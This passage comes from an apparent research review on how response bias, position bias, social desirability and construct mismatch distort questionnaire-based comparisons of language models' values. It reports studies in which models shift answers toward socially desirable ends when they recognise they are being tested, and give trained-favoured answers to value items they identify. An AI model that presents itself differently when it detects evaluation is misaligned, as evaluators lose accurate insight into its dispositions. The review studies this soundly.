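The 63% should not be read as a measurement, because Meyer and colleagues tested no value questionnaire and the bias they found depended on the subject matter. It averaged 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality scales. A model's bias was fairly stable within one inventory but less so between different kinds of instrument. So a researcher can't correct a model's value scores by subtracting the bias measured on personality scales, because the two biases may differ.

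The figure for proprietary models is also uncertain. Their forward and reverse averages were positively correlated, but more weakly than those of the open-weight models. By the formula above, any positive correlation means that bias accounts for more than half the variance and that an all-forward scale orders fewer than 75% of random pairs correctly. But a correlation across ten models is very imprecise, and Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive only. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the models that people comparing value scores are usually interested in.

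Each model also counts as one respondent, tested in its default state. A different instruction might change its response bias, and Meyer and colleagues say it is an open question what should count as an individual model.

Low variance in θ is also ambiguous. Most models in the data score near the midpoint on every trait. Their dispositions may be alike, but some of the apparent similarity may come from answers that hardly depend on the item. For example, a model that answers 5 to everything gets an estimated θ of exactly 3, because its answers to forward and reverse items cancel, and it has no room left on the scale to show any disposition.

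### Preferences for a label, a position or a word

In an early study, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) measured how much of the difference between models came from the labels and order of the answer options. They gave 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer and repeated the questions with the answers in different orders. They defined "A-bias" as the average probability of choosing the option labelled A minus the probability expected from an even split, so a model that always picks A out of two options has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

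With the answers in their original order, the spread of probability over the answers varied more between models than between questions. The researchers then averaged each model's responses over the different orders. After this, base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave every answer to a question nearly equal probability, whatever the model's size. The original differences between the base models therefore came mostly from the answers' labels and order. Models trained to follow instructions kept more variation between questions, but randomising the order still greatly changed how the models ranked by their similarity to groups in the US population.

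Here, identical questions clearly produced differences that were mostly bias. The implications for values are less clear. A language model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split may be a sensible answer to a census question. The researchers also compared models with people on opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey, and again found that models seemed closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

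These models are now old, and newer ones are less affected by position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They put the correct answer in the same position on every question and compared each model's accuracy for its best and worst positions. When models answered directly, the difference was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 12.1 for the much larger Qwen3-235B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, the difference in English was at most 5.1 points for all eight models tested. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before it answers showed less position bias than the standard version.

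Tests with exam questions probably understate how much position affects answers to value questionnaires. A value dilemma offers two defensible options, so position can influence the choice more than when a model can identify a correct answer. Researchers who use value questionnaires also often tell models not to explain their answers, which resembles the direct condition, where position had a larger effect. The differences between models also depended on the language. With step-by-step prompting in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points between positions and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.2. In English, with direct answers, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied less than DeepSeek-V4's.

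If all models preferred the same position, part of the bias would cancel in a comparison between them, but the evidence conflicts on whether they do. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* that every model they tested favoured the last option, though some much more strongly than others. By contrast, *SCOPE* (2025) reports that on questions with five options, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models favoured the first option, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the fourth or fifth. Didenko and colleagues conclude from the literature that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is disputed.

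The direction of the bias can even change within one model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines how models change their answers under pressure from a user, found only small effects of order in most current models. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely, and towards the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. This reversal makes it hard to treat the bias as a fixed property of the model, or as one that all models share.

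*CCD-Bench* (2025) comes closer to value questionnaires. It gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options, each representing the outlook of a different group of countries. An option's position had little effect on the models' choices (0.05 to 0.09 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). There was a mild preference for the first position. When models chose a given outlook, it was listed first up to 15.6% of the time, instead of the expected 10%. These results are encouraging, but they pool all 17 models. If half the models favoured early positions and half favoured late ones, the pooled effect could be small even though the models differed greatly.

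*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), an early comparison of nine models, found that no model matched the known human pattern across all five survey biases it examined. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied agreement in particular by giving five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. A neutral wording might ask whether a contract clause was valid or void, while others asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the clause was valid. Replacing the neutral choice with a plain yes-or-no question in English increased the share of negative verdicts by 15 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and by 41 for Mistral Small. Braun concludes that the models lean towards answering "no", regardless of what "no" means in the question.

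Braun's own English counts suggest a different reading. The "agree" and "disagree" questions work like a pair of forward- and reverse-keyed items. A model without a lean should answer yes to one as often as it answers no to the other, so its average share of yes answers across the two wordings should be 50%. The average is 49% for GPT-4o and between 60% and 65% for the other four models. By this calculation, the four lean towards "yes" by similar amounts and GPT-4o hardly leans at all, though some of the apparent lean may come from confusion over the word "disagree". Most of the bias would cancel out in comparisons among the four, but it would remain in comparisons between any of them and GPT-4o. Braun found no clear pattern across models for German and Polish.

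### Answers that make a model look good

Meyer and colleagues' bias share leaves out social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. People generally regard agreeableness as desirable, so this bias shifts a model's answers toward agreeing with forward-keyed agreeableness items and disagreeing with reverse-keyed ones. A truly agreeable respondent would answer the same way, so the decomposition counts this bias as part of θ. The probabilities calculated above therefore apply to the order of the models' dispositions and desirability bias combined. The order of their dispositions alone could be less accurate.

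In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) provoked social desirability bias in eight models by varying how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire appeared in each prompt. A single item gives a model little sign that it is taking a personality test. With five items per prompt, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the test more than 90% of the time. The researchers measured how far scores moved, in human standard deviations, when a prompt contained ten items instead of one.

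| Model | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |

The scores of all eight models moved towards the desirable end, which is the best evidence here of a bias with a common direction. But the largest shift was almost six times the smallest, and each developer's larger or newer model shifted more. Proprietary models had less response bias in Meyer and colleagues' study, while the more capable models here had more social desirability bias, so capability seems to have opposite effects on the two kinds of bias.

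How much of this shift cancels when two models are compared depends on the pair. GPT-4 and Llama 3 moved by nearly the same amount, so only 0.08 standard deviations of the shift would remain in the gap between them, on average over the traits. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, 0.80 would remain, so if they had the same scores with one item per prompt, the newer model would look kinder and calmer with ten. These figures cover only the change from one item to ten, not any desirability bias already present in answers to single items.

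When the researchers reverse-keyed all the items and put 20 in a prompt, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. If the shift had come only from a tendency to agree, reversing the items should have changed its direction.

A more recent study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026), confirms that desirability still affects ratings. In it, nine models played 50 invented characters with known personality profiles. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved the scores strongly towards the desirable end in all nine models. This shows that the scales are easy to fake, but it is weaker evidence of how much a model fakes when no one asks it to, which is what would affect a normal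 comparison.

Both studies concern personality, and the result may not transfer fully to values. Rozen and colleagues found no significant difference between presenting PVQ items one at a time and presenting them together in the Llama models they tested. Desirability may also work differently in the PVQ, because all of its portraits describe people pursuing something they consider worthwhile. Still, it is more socially acceptable to endorse a portrait of someone who helps friends than one of someone who wants to be rich. If models differ in how strongly they avoid endorsing portraits like the second, some of the gap between their power scores will reflect that difference.

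### What the models have in common

Ratings of single words give a clearer picture of which errors are common to all models. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is. (Wulff is also one of the researchers behind the study of 56 models.) They repeated each rating five times, which produced about 75 million ratings, and split each rating into parts:

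rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term is the part of a word's rating on which the models agree. The model term is a constant by which one model rates every word higher or lower than the others do, much like the response bias b. The term for model and word together is what remains of a model's rating of a word after removing the first two terms, and the researchers regard it as the model's real individuality.

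The models' agreement about words accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, the largest systematic share. Some of that agreement may be shared error, since the models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's, between 0.48 and 0.67 on average. Errors that all ten models share do not distort comparisons between them, as supporters of such comparisons argue.

The models' individual responses to particular words made up another 16.9% on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. So the models differ in ways that a general habit of rating high or low can't explain, which is more encouraging than the result for personality questionnaires.

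Morality, the property closest to values, stood out for its substantial model term. Some models rated words in general as more moral than other models did. This could reflect a response bias or a real difference in how leniently the models judge morality. The models rated every word on the same scale in the same direction, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Raw PVQ scores have the same ambiguity.

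## What happens when the questions miss the intended value?

A model without any response bias can still get a misleading value score if the questions measure something other than the intended value. The 40-item PVQ (PVQ-40) includes a portrait of a person who tries hard to avoid getting sick, and the answer "very much like me" counts towards security. A language model has no body to keep healthy, so its rating may depend more on how willing it is to talk as if it had a body than on how much it values security.

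### Leaving something out and picking something up

Construct underrepresentation means that a questionnaire leaves out part of the construct it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than that construct causes differences in scores. Both terms belong to validity theory, the study of which conclusions a test score can justify. The psychologist Samuel Messick treated them as the two main threats to a test's validity, and a questionnaire can have both problems.

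The four tradition portraits in the PVQ-40 cover contentment with what one has, religious observance, keeping up customs, and modesty. A shorter scale that asked only about customs would underrepresent tradition. To see what this does to a score gap, suppose that tradition consists in equal parts of attachment to customs and religious observance. Model A stands at 5 on customs and 2 on religion, and model B at 4 and 5. Their positions on tradition are 3.5 and 4.5, but a scale about customs gives them 5 and 4. A appears to be a point ahead when it is really a point behind. The omission is the same for both models, yet it doesn't cancel, because

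error in the gap = (Δcustoms − Δreligion) / 2

which is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 points. The error would disappear only if A and B differed by the same amount on both halves of the construct.

The portrait that begins "Religious belief is important to them" could cause irrelevant variance. A model that always says it is an AI without a religion may answer "not like me at all", even if its advice to users strongly favours religious customs. Another model may answer as a person would. Part of the gap between their tradition scores then comes from how they describe themselves.

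### How an identical flaw reverses the order

Suppose that every model's score is

score = λθ + γη

where θ is the model's position on the intended value and η is its position on an unintended trait. The weights λ and γ describe how strongly the questions pick up each of them. They belong to the questionnaire, so they are the same for every model. The score gap between two models is

score gap = λΔθ + γΔη

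Suppose λ = 0.3 and γ = 0.7, model A has θ = 5 and η = 2, and model B has θ = 3 and η = 4. A scores 1.5 + 1.4 = 2.9 and B scores 0.9 + 2.8 = 3.7. B scores 0.8 higher even though A is two points higher on the intended value, because B's lead on the unintended trait adds 1.4 points, which outweighs the 0.6 points A gains from its lead on the value.

The flaw cancels only if the models are equal on η. For the ranking alone to be correct, B's lead on η must be smaller than 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86 points. If λ is zero, the gap is γΔη, which does not reflect the intended value at all. Such a scale could still look excellent, because answers to its items would be consistent with one another and repeated runs would give the same result.

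How often the questionnaire ranks two models in the wrong order also depends on whether η is related to the value. The following percentages apply when θ and η are normally distributed across models with equal variances and the weights are still 0.3 and 0.7. If θ and η are unrelated, the questionnaire ranks about 63% of random pairs correctly, according to the formula used earlier for response bias. If they correlate at +0.5, so that models with more of the value also tend to have more of the unintended trait, the figure rises to about 76%. At −0.5 it falls to about 47%, slightly worse than chance.

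Balanced keying removes the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured. But neither balanced keying nor more questions of the same kind will help if η depends on what an item means.

### What the unintended trait may be

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for differences between models that appear across many questionnaires. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion, thinking style, well-being and values, with one item per prompt. Only one of the 45 measures Schwartz's values, so applying the result to value questionnaires requires some extrapolation.

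The researchers gave each model one score per questionnaire, a weighted sum of the questionnaire's items. They chose the weights to reflect a main pattern in the models' own answers to that questionnaire. Then they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combination of the 45 scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next for 12.0%. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the largest component among 50 models would have accounted for roughly 8%. The first component correlated with 32 of the 45 scores at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

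So a large part of what looks like 45 different psychological profiles is one difference between models. But the 47.1% doesn't apply directly to published value scores, because the weights came from the models' answers, not the questionnaires' scoring keys. A standard score for tradition, for example, could follow the component more or less closely than that.

Plisiecki and colleagues think the component partly reflects how readily a model claims inner experience. In one test, they had the models answer again as a typical human. If models disagree about an item because some claim feelings and others don't, they should disagree less when they answer as someone else. The variance between models did fall, by about 61% on a typical item. The 20 items with the largest relative drop include two about Schwartz's values, "I seek out pleasure in life" and "I value my creativity and individuality".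 On the item about pleasure, the variance was almost 16 times as large under the neutral prompt as when the models answered as a human.

This is the study's most direct evidence about values, and it suggests that models answer questions about pleasure differently largely because some answer as beings that can enjoy things and others don't. A more mundane explanation is that all the models can roughly predict what a typical person would answer, so asking for that answer makes them more alike on any subject. But that doesn't easily explain why some items change so much more than others.

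In another test, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much an item concerns inner life and how good a person looks by agreeing with it. The researchers could compare the ratings with the item's correlation with the component for 289 items. With the other properties held constant, items about inner life had more positive correlations (a standardised coefficient of 0.23, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.41), and socially desirable items had more negative ones (−0.41, interval −0.65 to −0.16). None of the other four properties had a clear effect.

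Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variance in these correlations, leaving most of it unexplained. This figure is about variation between items in how closely they follow the component, so it doesn't mean that inner experience and desirability explain 22.1% of the differences between models.

A tendency to agree with items regardless of their content could explain part of the rest. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire about motivation, and one of them is "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". The standard BIS/BAS answer scale runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that scale, models with high component scores tend to agree that criticism hurts and that they struggle to find time for a haircut. The negative correlation for the criticism item would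 then not contradict the inner-experience reading. These models may be answering as if they were human, or they may agree with almost anything, in which case the component overlaps with ordinary response bias.

Whatever the component is, models differ widely on it, even within one developer's range. Scores ran from −10.34 for GPT-5.4-Pro to 8.05 for Cohere's small Command R7B. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, almost 12 points (about two and a half standard deviations) above the Pro version. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were even further apart, at 5.52 and −7.54. Two versions of the same model therefore can't be assumed to share their errors. If a value scale shifted by just 0.2 points for each standard deviation of this component, half a point of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro on that scale would have nothing to do with the value.

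The distance between two models also depends on the instructions. In a third condition, the researchers told the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own functioning resembles the human experience in question. The models were then ranked on a score closely related to the component, and their rankings under this prompt and the neutral one correlated at only 0.48.

Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that a difference between two models' questionnaire scores can't automatically count as a difference in the human trait. They don't show that any particular value score is wrong, or claim that high-scoring models have experiences. They also don't claim to know where the component comes from. They guess that it comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but note that differences among models from the same developer make it doubtful that developers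 aim for it.

### Ranking a model's values in two ways

Researchers can check whether a value questionnaire measures the wrong thing by measuring the same values without asking the model to describe itself. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* for eight open-weight models, two each from Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. They needed texts that express known values, and took them from a dataset that some of them had built.

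Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) made that dataset in *Value Portrait* because they distrusted the labels in older ones. Researchers commonly label a text by asking people or a language model which value it expresses. Han and colleagues took samples from two such datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, and asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts. If a label is right, people who score high on that value should find the text more similar to their thoughts. Only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items matched their labels. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write responses that expressed particular values, and about 11% of these matched the intended value. These results suggest that a text can seem to express a value and still fail to measure it, and that texts which do measure it are much harder to write.

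They therefore had GPT-4o write five varied responses to each of 104 real queries, without aiming at any value. The queries came from chatbot users, a Reddit forum and an advice column. About 46 people rated each of the 520 responses for similarity to their own thoughts, and all 681 participants completed the 21-item PVQ (PVQ-21). A response counts towards benevolence, for example, if its ratings correlate at 0.3 or more with the raters' benevolence scores.

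Song and colleagues calculated the logarithm of the probability that the model would give each response to its query, then averaged these over all the responses that count towards a value. A value ranks high if the model is relatively likely to produce those responses.

These generation scores can't be compared between models. Benevolence scores −266 in Gemma 3 27B and −124 in Qwen3-235B, but that difference is not evidence about benevolence. Song and colleagues compared the ranking of the ten values within each model, so their results are only indirect evidence about the gap between A and B.

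The PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 ranked a model's values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The PVQ-40 and the generation scores correlated at only 0.31, ranging from −0.08 for Qwen3-30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B. The agreement between the two questionnaires is therefore poor evidence that either measures the values a model tends to express in its replies.

A comparison between models could survive this if the PVQ distorted every model's ranking in the same way. Song and colleagues conclude that no value moves in the same direction in all eight models. Ranking the ten values from their published PVQ-40 and generation scores mostly confirms this but turns up two exceptions, hedonism and power. The table gives each value's rank on the PVQ-40, followed by its rank by generation score. (Tied values share an average rank.)

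| Model | Hedonism | Power | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 → 10 | 10 → 4 | 8.5 → 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 → 10 | 10 → 5 | 6.5 → 2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.5 → 10 | 10 → 9 | 2 → 7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7.5 → 8 | 7.5 → 3 | 6 → 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 → 9 | 10 → 8 | 4.5 → 10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.5 → 10 | 10 → 9 | 8 → 7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3 → 9 | 10 → 3 | 9 → 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4 → 10 | 10 → 6 | 8 → 9 |

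In every model, hedonism ranks lower by generation score than on the PVQ-40, and power ranks higher. These look like shared errors, so some of their effect would cancel out when models are compared. But the shifts differ in size. Power rises seven places in Qwen3-30B and one place in Qwen2.5-72B. The PVQ-40 also ranks power last in seven models, where it can't fall any further, so even random differences between the methods would tend to raise it.

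Tradition rises in four models and falls in the other four. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 120B both rank it around sixth on the PVQ-40, but by generation score it is second in Gemma and last in GPT-OSS. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would report that the two models give tradition almost the same priority.

### Questions whose purpose is easy to recognise

Song and colleagues suspect that models recognise which value a PVQ item measures. They showed seven of the models each item with the definition of a value and asked whether the item measured that value. The average score was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the responses from *Value Portrait*, where 1 means perfect identification. Even a simple program that compares the meanings of texts matched 78% of the PVQ-40 portraits to the right definition. A model that recognises a portrait as being about power can give the answer its training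 favours for power, even if it behaves differently in other situations. In the λ and γ formula, η would then be the model's tendency to give the favoured answer to a question it recognises.

This would also explain why ratings of items for the same value are so similar. The value an item belongs to accounted for 53% of the variance in a model's PVQ-40 ratings, compared with 23% expected if the value labels were random. It accounted for 4% of the variance in the generation scores, which is what random labels would give.

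To test the explanation, the researchers rewrote all 40 portraits to make the value less obvious. For example, someone who thinks it best to do things in traditional ways became someone who cooks their grandmother's dishes on the same dates every year. The share of variance that the values explained fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and the change wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.078). The average correlation with the generation ranking rose from 0.31 to 0.42. On a personality questionnaire, the same kind of rewriting reduced the share from 49% to 24%, and the share fell in every model.

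For values, the experiment is suggestive at best. The treatment was also mild, since the models' ability to identify the value fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. Rewriting questions to make the value harder to recognise can also worsen both kinds of mismatch. For example, a scene about a grandmother's cooking covers less of tradition than the general statement it replaces, and a model may react to the human life in the scene.

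Song and colleagues compared four base models with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. After this training, the models answered the original portraits for the same value more consistently, and the average share of variance explained rose from 42% to 61%. The share hardly changed for the rewritten portraits. Four pairs of models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that training teaches models how to answer questions about values they recognise.

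This training affected scores very unevenly, raising the PVQ-40 benevolence score by 2.22 points in Gemma 3 4B and by 0.003 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase belongs in the comparison if it is a real change in disposition, but if it is mostly a learned way of answering, it adds more than two points of error to the gap between these two models. The generation scores are weak evidence for the second reading. For benevolence, universalism and agreeableness, questionnaire scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while generation scores rose in seven and fell in five.

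Giving the models a persona produced a similar split. When Song and colleagues told seven models to be, for instance, elderly or right-wing, the PVQ-40 scores shifted broadly in the direction in which those groups differ from other people. The average similarity between the models' shifts and the human differences was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For the generation scores it was −0.03. The models can evidently give the answers people would expect from an elderly person, but mainly when the question makes the value plain.

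### Is the generation measure the poor match?

A defender of the PVQ can argue, with good reason, that a correlation of 0.31 shows only that the two methods disagree, and that the generation scores may be the ones that miss the values.

The generation ranking depends heavily on how the log-probabilities of the words in a response are combined. Song and colleagues added them up, which penalises long responses. When they used the average per word-piece instead, the correlation with the PVQ-40 fell from 0.31 to −0.04. The methods disagree under both calculations, but the size of the disagreement changes. Response length could also explain the uniform fall of hedonism, if the responses that count towards it are longer.

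Some models would also rarely write the responses they were scored on. For both Gemma models, the most probable of the five prepared responses typically ranked 11th, behind all ten replies the researchers had sampled from the model itself. The most probable of several unlikely responses may not reveal much about how a model behaves.

The value labels in *Value Portrait* are also uncertain. With about 46 raters, chance alone produces a correlation of 0.3 or more about 2% of the time. The dataset has 520 responses and ten values, or 5,200 response-value pairs, so there would be around 110 labels even if no response were related to any value. Song and colleagues used 286 labels, so by this rough calculation up to two fifths of them could be due to chance.

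Song and colleagues derived the labels from half the raters and tested them on the other half's average ratings. The labels explained 8.4% of the variance in those ratings, compared with the 2.3% expected if the labels were meaningless. The same labels explained 2.2% of the variance in the models' generation scores. So the responses contain some information about people's values, and the dataset alone can't explain the lack of any pattern in the models.

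The check has two weaknesses. People's value profiles predicted their ratings of new responses only weakly, with a partial correlation of 0.06, and for personality traits the labels explained no significant share of the variation in ratings. More importantly, people rated responses they were shown, while the models' scores are probabilities of writing those responses. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the human result as a reference point, not a direct comparison.

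A fairer comparison would have models rate the responses, as the people did. Han and colleagues had already tried this, asking 44 models to rate how similar each response was to their own thoughts. The ratings of responses for the same value agreed well, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.76 for tradition and 0.96 for power. The texts that show no pattern in a model's probabilities therefore seem to show one in its ratings. That would mean part of the disagreement comes from the difference between rating a text and writing one, and less of it from the wording of the PVQ. But response bias and a larger number of items both raise alpha, so high values are easier to get here.

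So neither method can be the standard for judging the other, and neither provides an estimate of λ or γ for any value. The defender's reply still doesn't support the claim that errors are shared. If both methods measured the same values and each distorted every model's ranking in the same way, tradition would not rise in half the models and fall in the other half. Some of these movements may be random, since the methods measure tradition with four portraits and ten scenarios. If the movements are not random, either the two methods measure different things or at least one has errors that differ from model to model.

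## Must measurement be equivalent before models are compared?

Researchers who compare countries have long faced the problem of unequal errors. Many of them will compare two groups' averages only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance. This means that respondents with the same latent position get the same expected scores whichever group they belong to. Other researchers think this requirement is a mistake. The dispute matters for models because saying that two models share a bias is a claim about invariance.

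### What has to be equal

The theory starts with a single item. A respondent's rating of item i is

x_i = c_i + λ_i θ + noise

The intercept c_i is the expected rating from a respondent whose latent position is zero. The loading λ_i is how many points the rating rises when the latent position rises by one. They correspond to the earlier constant and stretch factor, but each item now has its own.

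*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a critique of giving human tests to AI, uses the psychometrician William Meredith's strict definition of equivalence. It requires respondents with the same latent position to have the same distribution of answers, including the same amount of noise, whichever group they belong to. Comparing averages requires less, so researchers distinguish several levels of equivalence.

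| Level | What is equal in all groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | The structure of the answers, but no scores |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | Changes and spreads within each group |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Average scores |

Suppose a new prompt raises model A's tradition score from 3.0 to 3.6 and model B's from 4.2 to 4.5. If the loadings are equal and the prompt doesn't change the intercepts, A's latent position has moved twice as far as B's, because each model's intercept cancels when its old score is subtracted from its new one. But equal loadings alone don't show that B values tradition more, because B's higher scores could come from higher intercepts.

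Averaged over the items of a scale, and leaving out noise, the gap between two models is

score gap = (c̄_A − c̄_B) + λ̄_A θ_A − λ̄_B θ_B

where the bars mark averages. To say that the bias is shared is to say that c̄_A equals c̄_B, which removes only the bracket. Different loadings stretch the two models' scores by different amounts, and that alone can reverse their order, as in the earlier example of stretched scales. The defence of shared bias therefore depends on equal loadings too, although its usual wording mentions only the bias.

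### Errors that offset each other

An item shows differential item functioning if respondents with the same latent position have different expected ratings on it depending on their group. Suppose models A and B put equal weight on security, but A rates the PVQ's portrait about avoiding sickness 2 and B rates it 5 because only B answers as if it had a body. The item then functions differently for the two models. The gap in expected ratings is the same at every latent position if only the item's intercept differs between groups, but it changes with the position if the loading differs.

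A total score can be fair even if some of its items are not. This can happen in two ways, which people easily confuse. The table shows the errors in two models' ratings of three portraits.

| | Portrait 1 | Portrait 2 | Portrait 3 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors, model A | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Shared errors, model B | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Offsetting errors, model A | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
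| Offsetting errors, model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the models share their errors, the gap between their scores is right and stays right if the researcher drops a portrait. When A and B share no errors but A's errors add up to zero across the three portraits, the gap is right only while all three count equally. Without the first portrait, A's mean error is −0.5 and the gap is off by half a point.

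Asking every model the same questions is no reason to expect one model's errors to offset each other. But a researcher can design the questionnaire so that they do, for example by using balanced keying to offset response bias.

This is a problem for anyone who requires a scale to pass an invariance test before making a comparison. Suppose two large groups of respondents have the same positions and response biases that A and B had earlier. The first group has a position of 4.2 and a bias of 0.8, and the second has a position of 3.7 and a bias of 1.5. On a balanced scale, the second group's intercepts are 0.7 higher on the forward-keyed items and 0.7 lower on the flipped reverse-keyed ones. Every item functions differently across the groups, so the scale fails the test for scalar invariance, but the gap between the total scores is exactly right.

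On an all-forward scale such as the PVQ, the second group's intercepts are 0.7 higher on every item. The groups average 5.0 and 5.2, just as two unbiased groups with latent positions of 5.0 and 5.2 would. No one observes θ directly, so no test on these ratings can distinguish the two cases. The scale therefore passes a test of measurement equivalence even though the gap between the groups has the wrong sign.

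Comparing two models by their total scores requires their average intercepts and average loadings to match. Invariance of every item would guarantee this but isn't necessary, and passing a test for it doesn't rule out a response bias that affects all the items in the same way.

### The dispute over emancipative values

The best-known dispute over invariance concerns an index that the political scientist Christian Welzel built from the World Values Survey. It combines twelve questions about personal autonomy, reproductive choice, gender equality and people's voice in politics into a score for "emancipative values". Welzel and his colleague Ronald Inglehart use country averages of such scores to explain why countries become democratic, among other things.

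To test an index like this, researchers fit the factor model to several groups at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then force them to be equal and check whether the model fits the answers much worse. Rudnev (2016) recalls trying this on an older index from the same research programme in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*. His models failed to converge because the countries differed too much.

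*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) tested the newer index across ten cultural zones and found that it failed even at the configural level. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was below 0.3, statistically insignificant or negative. Only the questions on choice, which ask how acceptable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are, proved comparable across countries, on a more lenient test that allows small differences.

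Welzel doesn't dispute that the index fails such tests. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a reply on Rudnev's blog, Welzel (2016) objects to making agreement between the items the main standard of quality, because scholars then throw out measures that have strong "external linkages" with the things they ought to be related to. These linkages are his best argument, since a score that only reflected misunderstandings shouldn't have them. According to Sokolov's summary, Welzel and Inglehart report that their value measures account for 60–80% of the differences between about 100 countries in dozens of indicators of development, cultural history and institutional performance.

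In *Non-Invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) add that tests often fail because ratings have a lowest and a highest option. When a group's average is close to one of them, its answers have little room to vary together. Suppose half of a population agrees with one yes-or-no item and 95% agree with another. Even if everyone who agrees with the less popular item also agrees with the popular one, the correlation between the items can't exceed 0.23. In a population where half the people agree with each item, it could reach 1. The loadings would differ between the two populations even though everyone understood the items the same way. Welzel and colleagues conclude that non-invariance can't prove a difference in understanding, and that it doesn't affect how an index relates to other variables.

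Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statisticians already have factor models for this kind of data. Such a model treats each answer as a coarse reading of a continuous inclination, with cut-off points between the options, and estimates how the inclinations correlate. In the example with 50% and 95%, it would show that the two items agree perfectly. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, defend their claim with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration. The arithmetic correctly explains why a standard test can fail, but it doesn't show that a scale that fails the test is comparable.

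Meuleman and colleagues' more important reply is that the external linkages can't show that value scores mean the same in each country, because a researcher who correlates the scores with democracy across countries has already assumed that they do. Sokolov describes how an error could produce such a correlation. Suppose the people of two countries are equally favourable towards something, but those in the first tend to choose extreme answers and those in the second avoid them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the first country's average could approach 4 and the second's 3. If the same habit affects a second question, the two questions will correlate across countries partly because of the habit. Averaging over thousands of people does not remove the error, because people in the same country share the habit.

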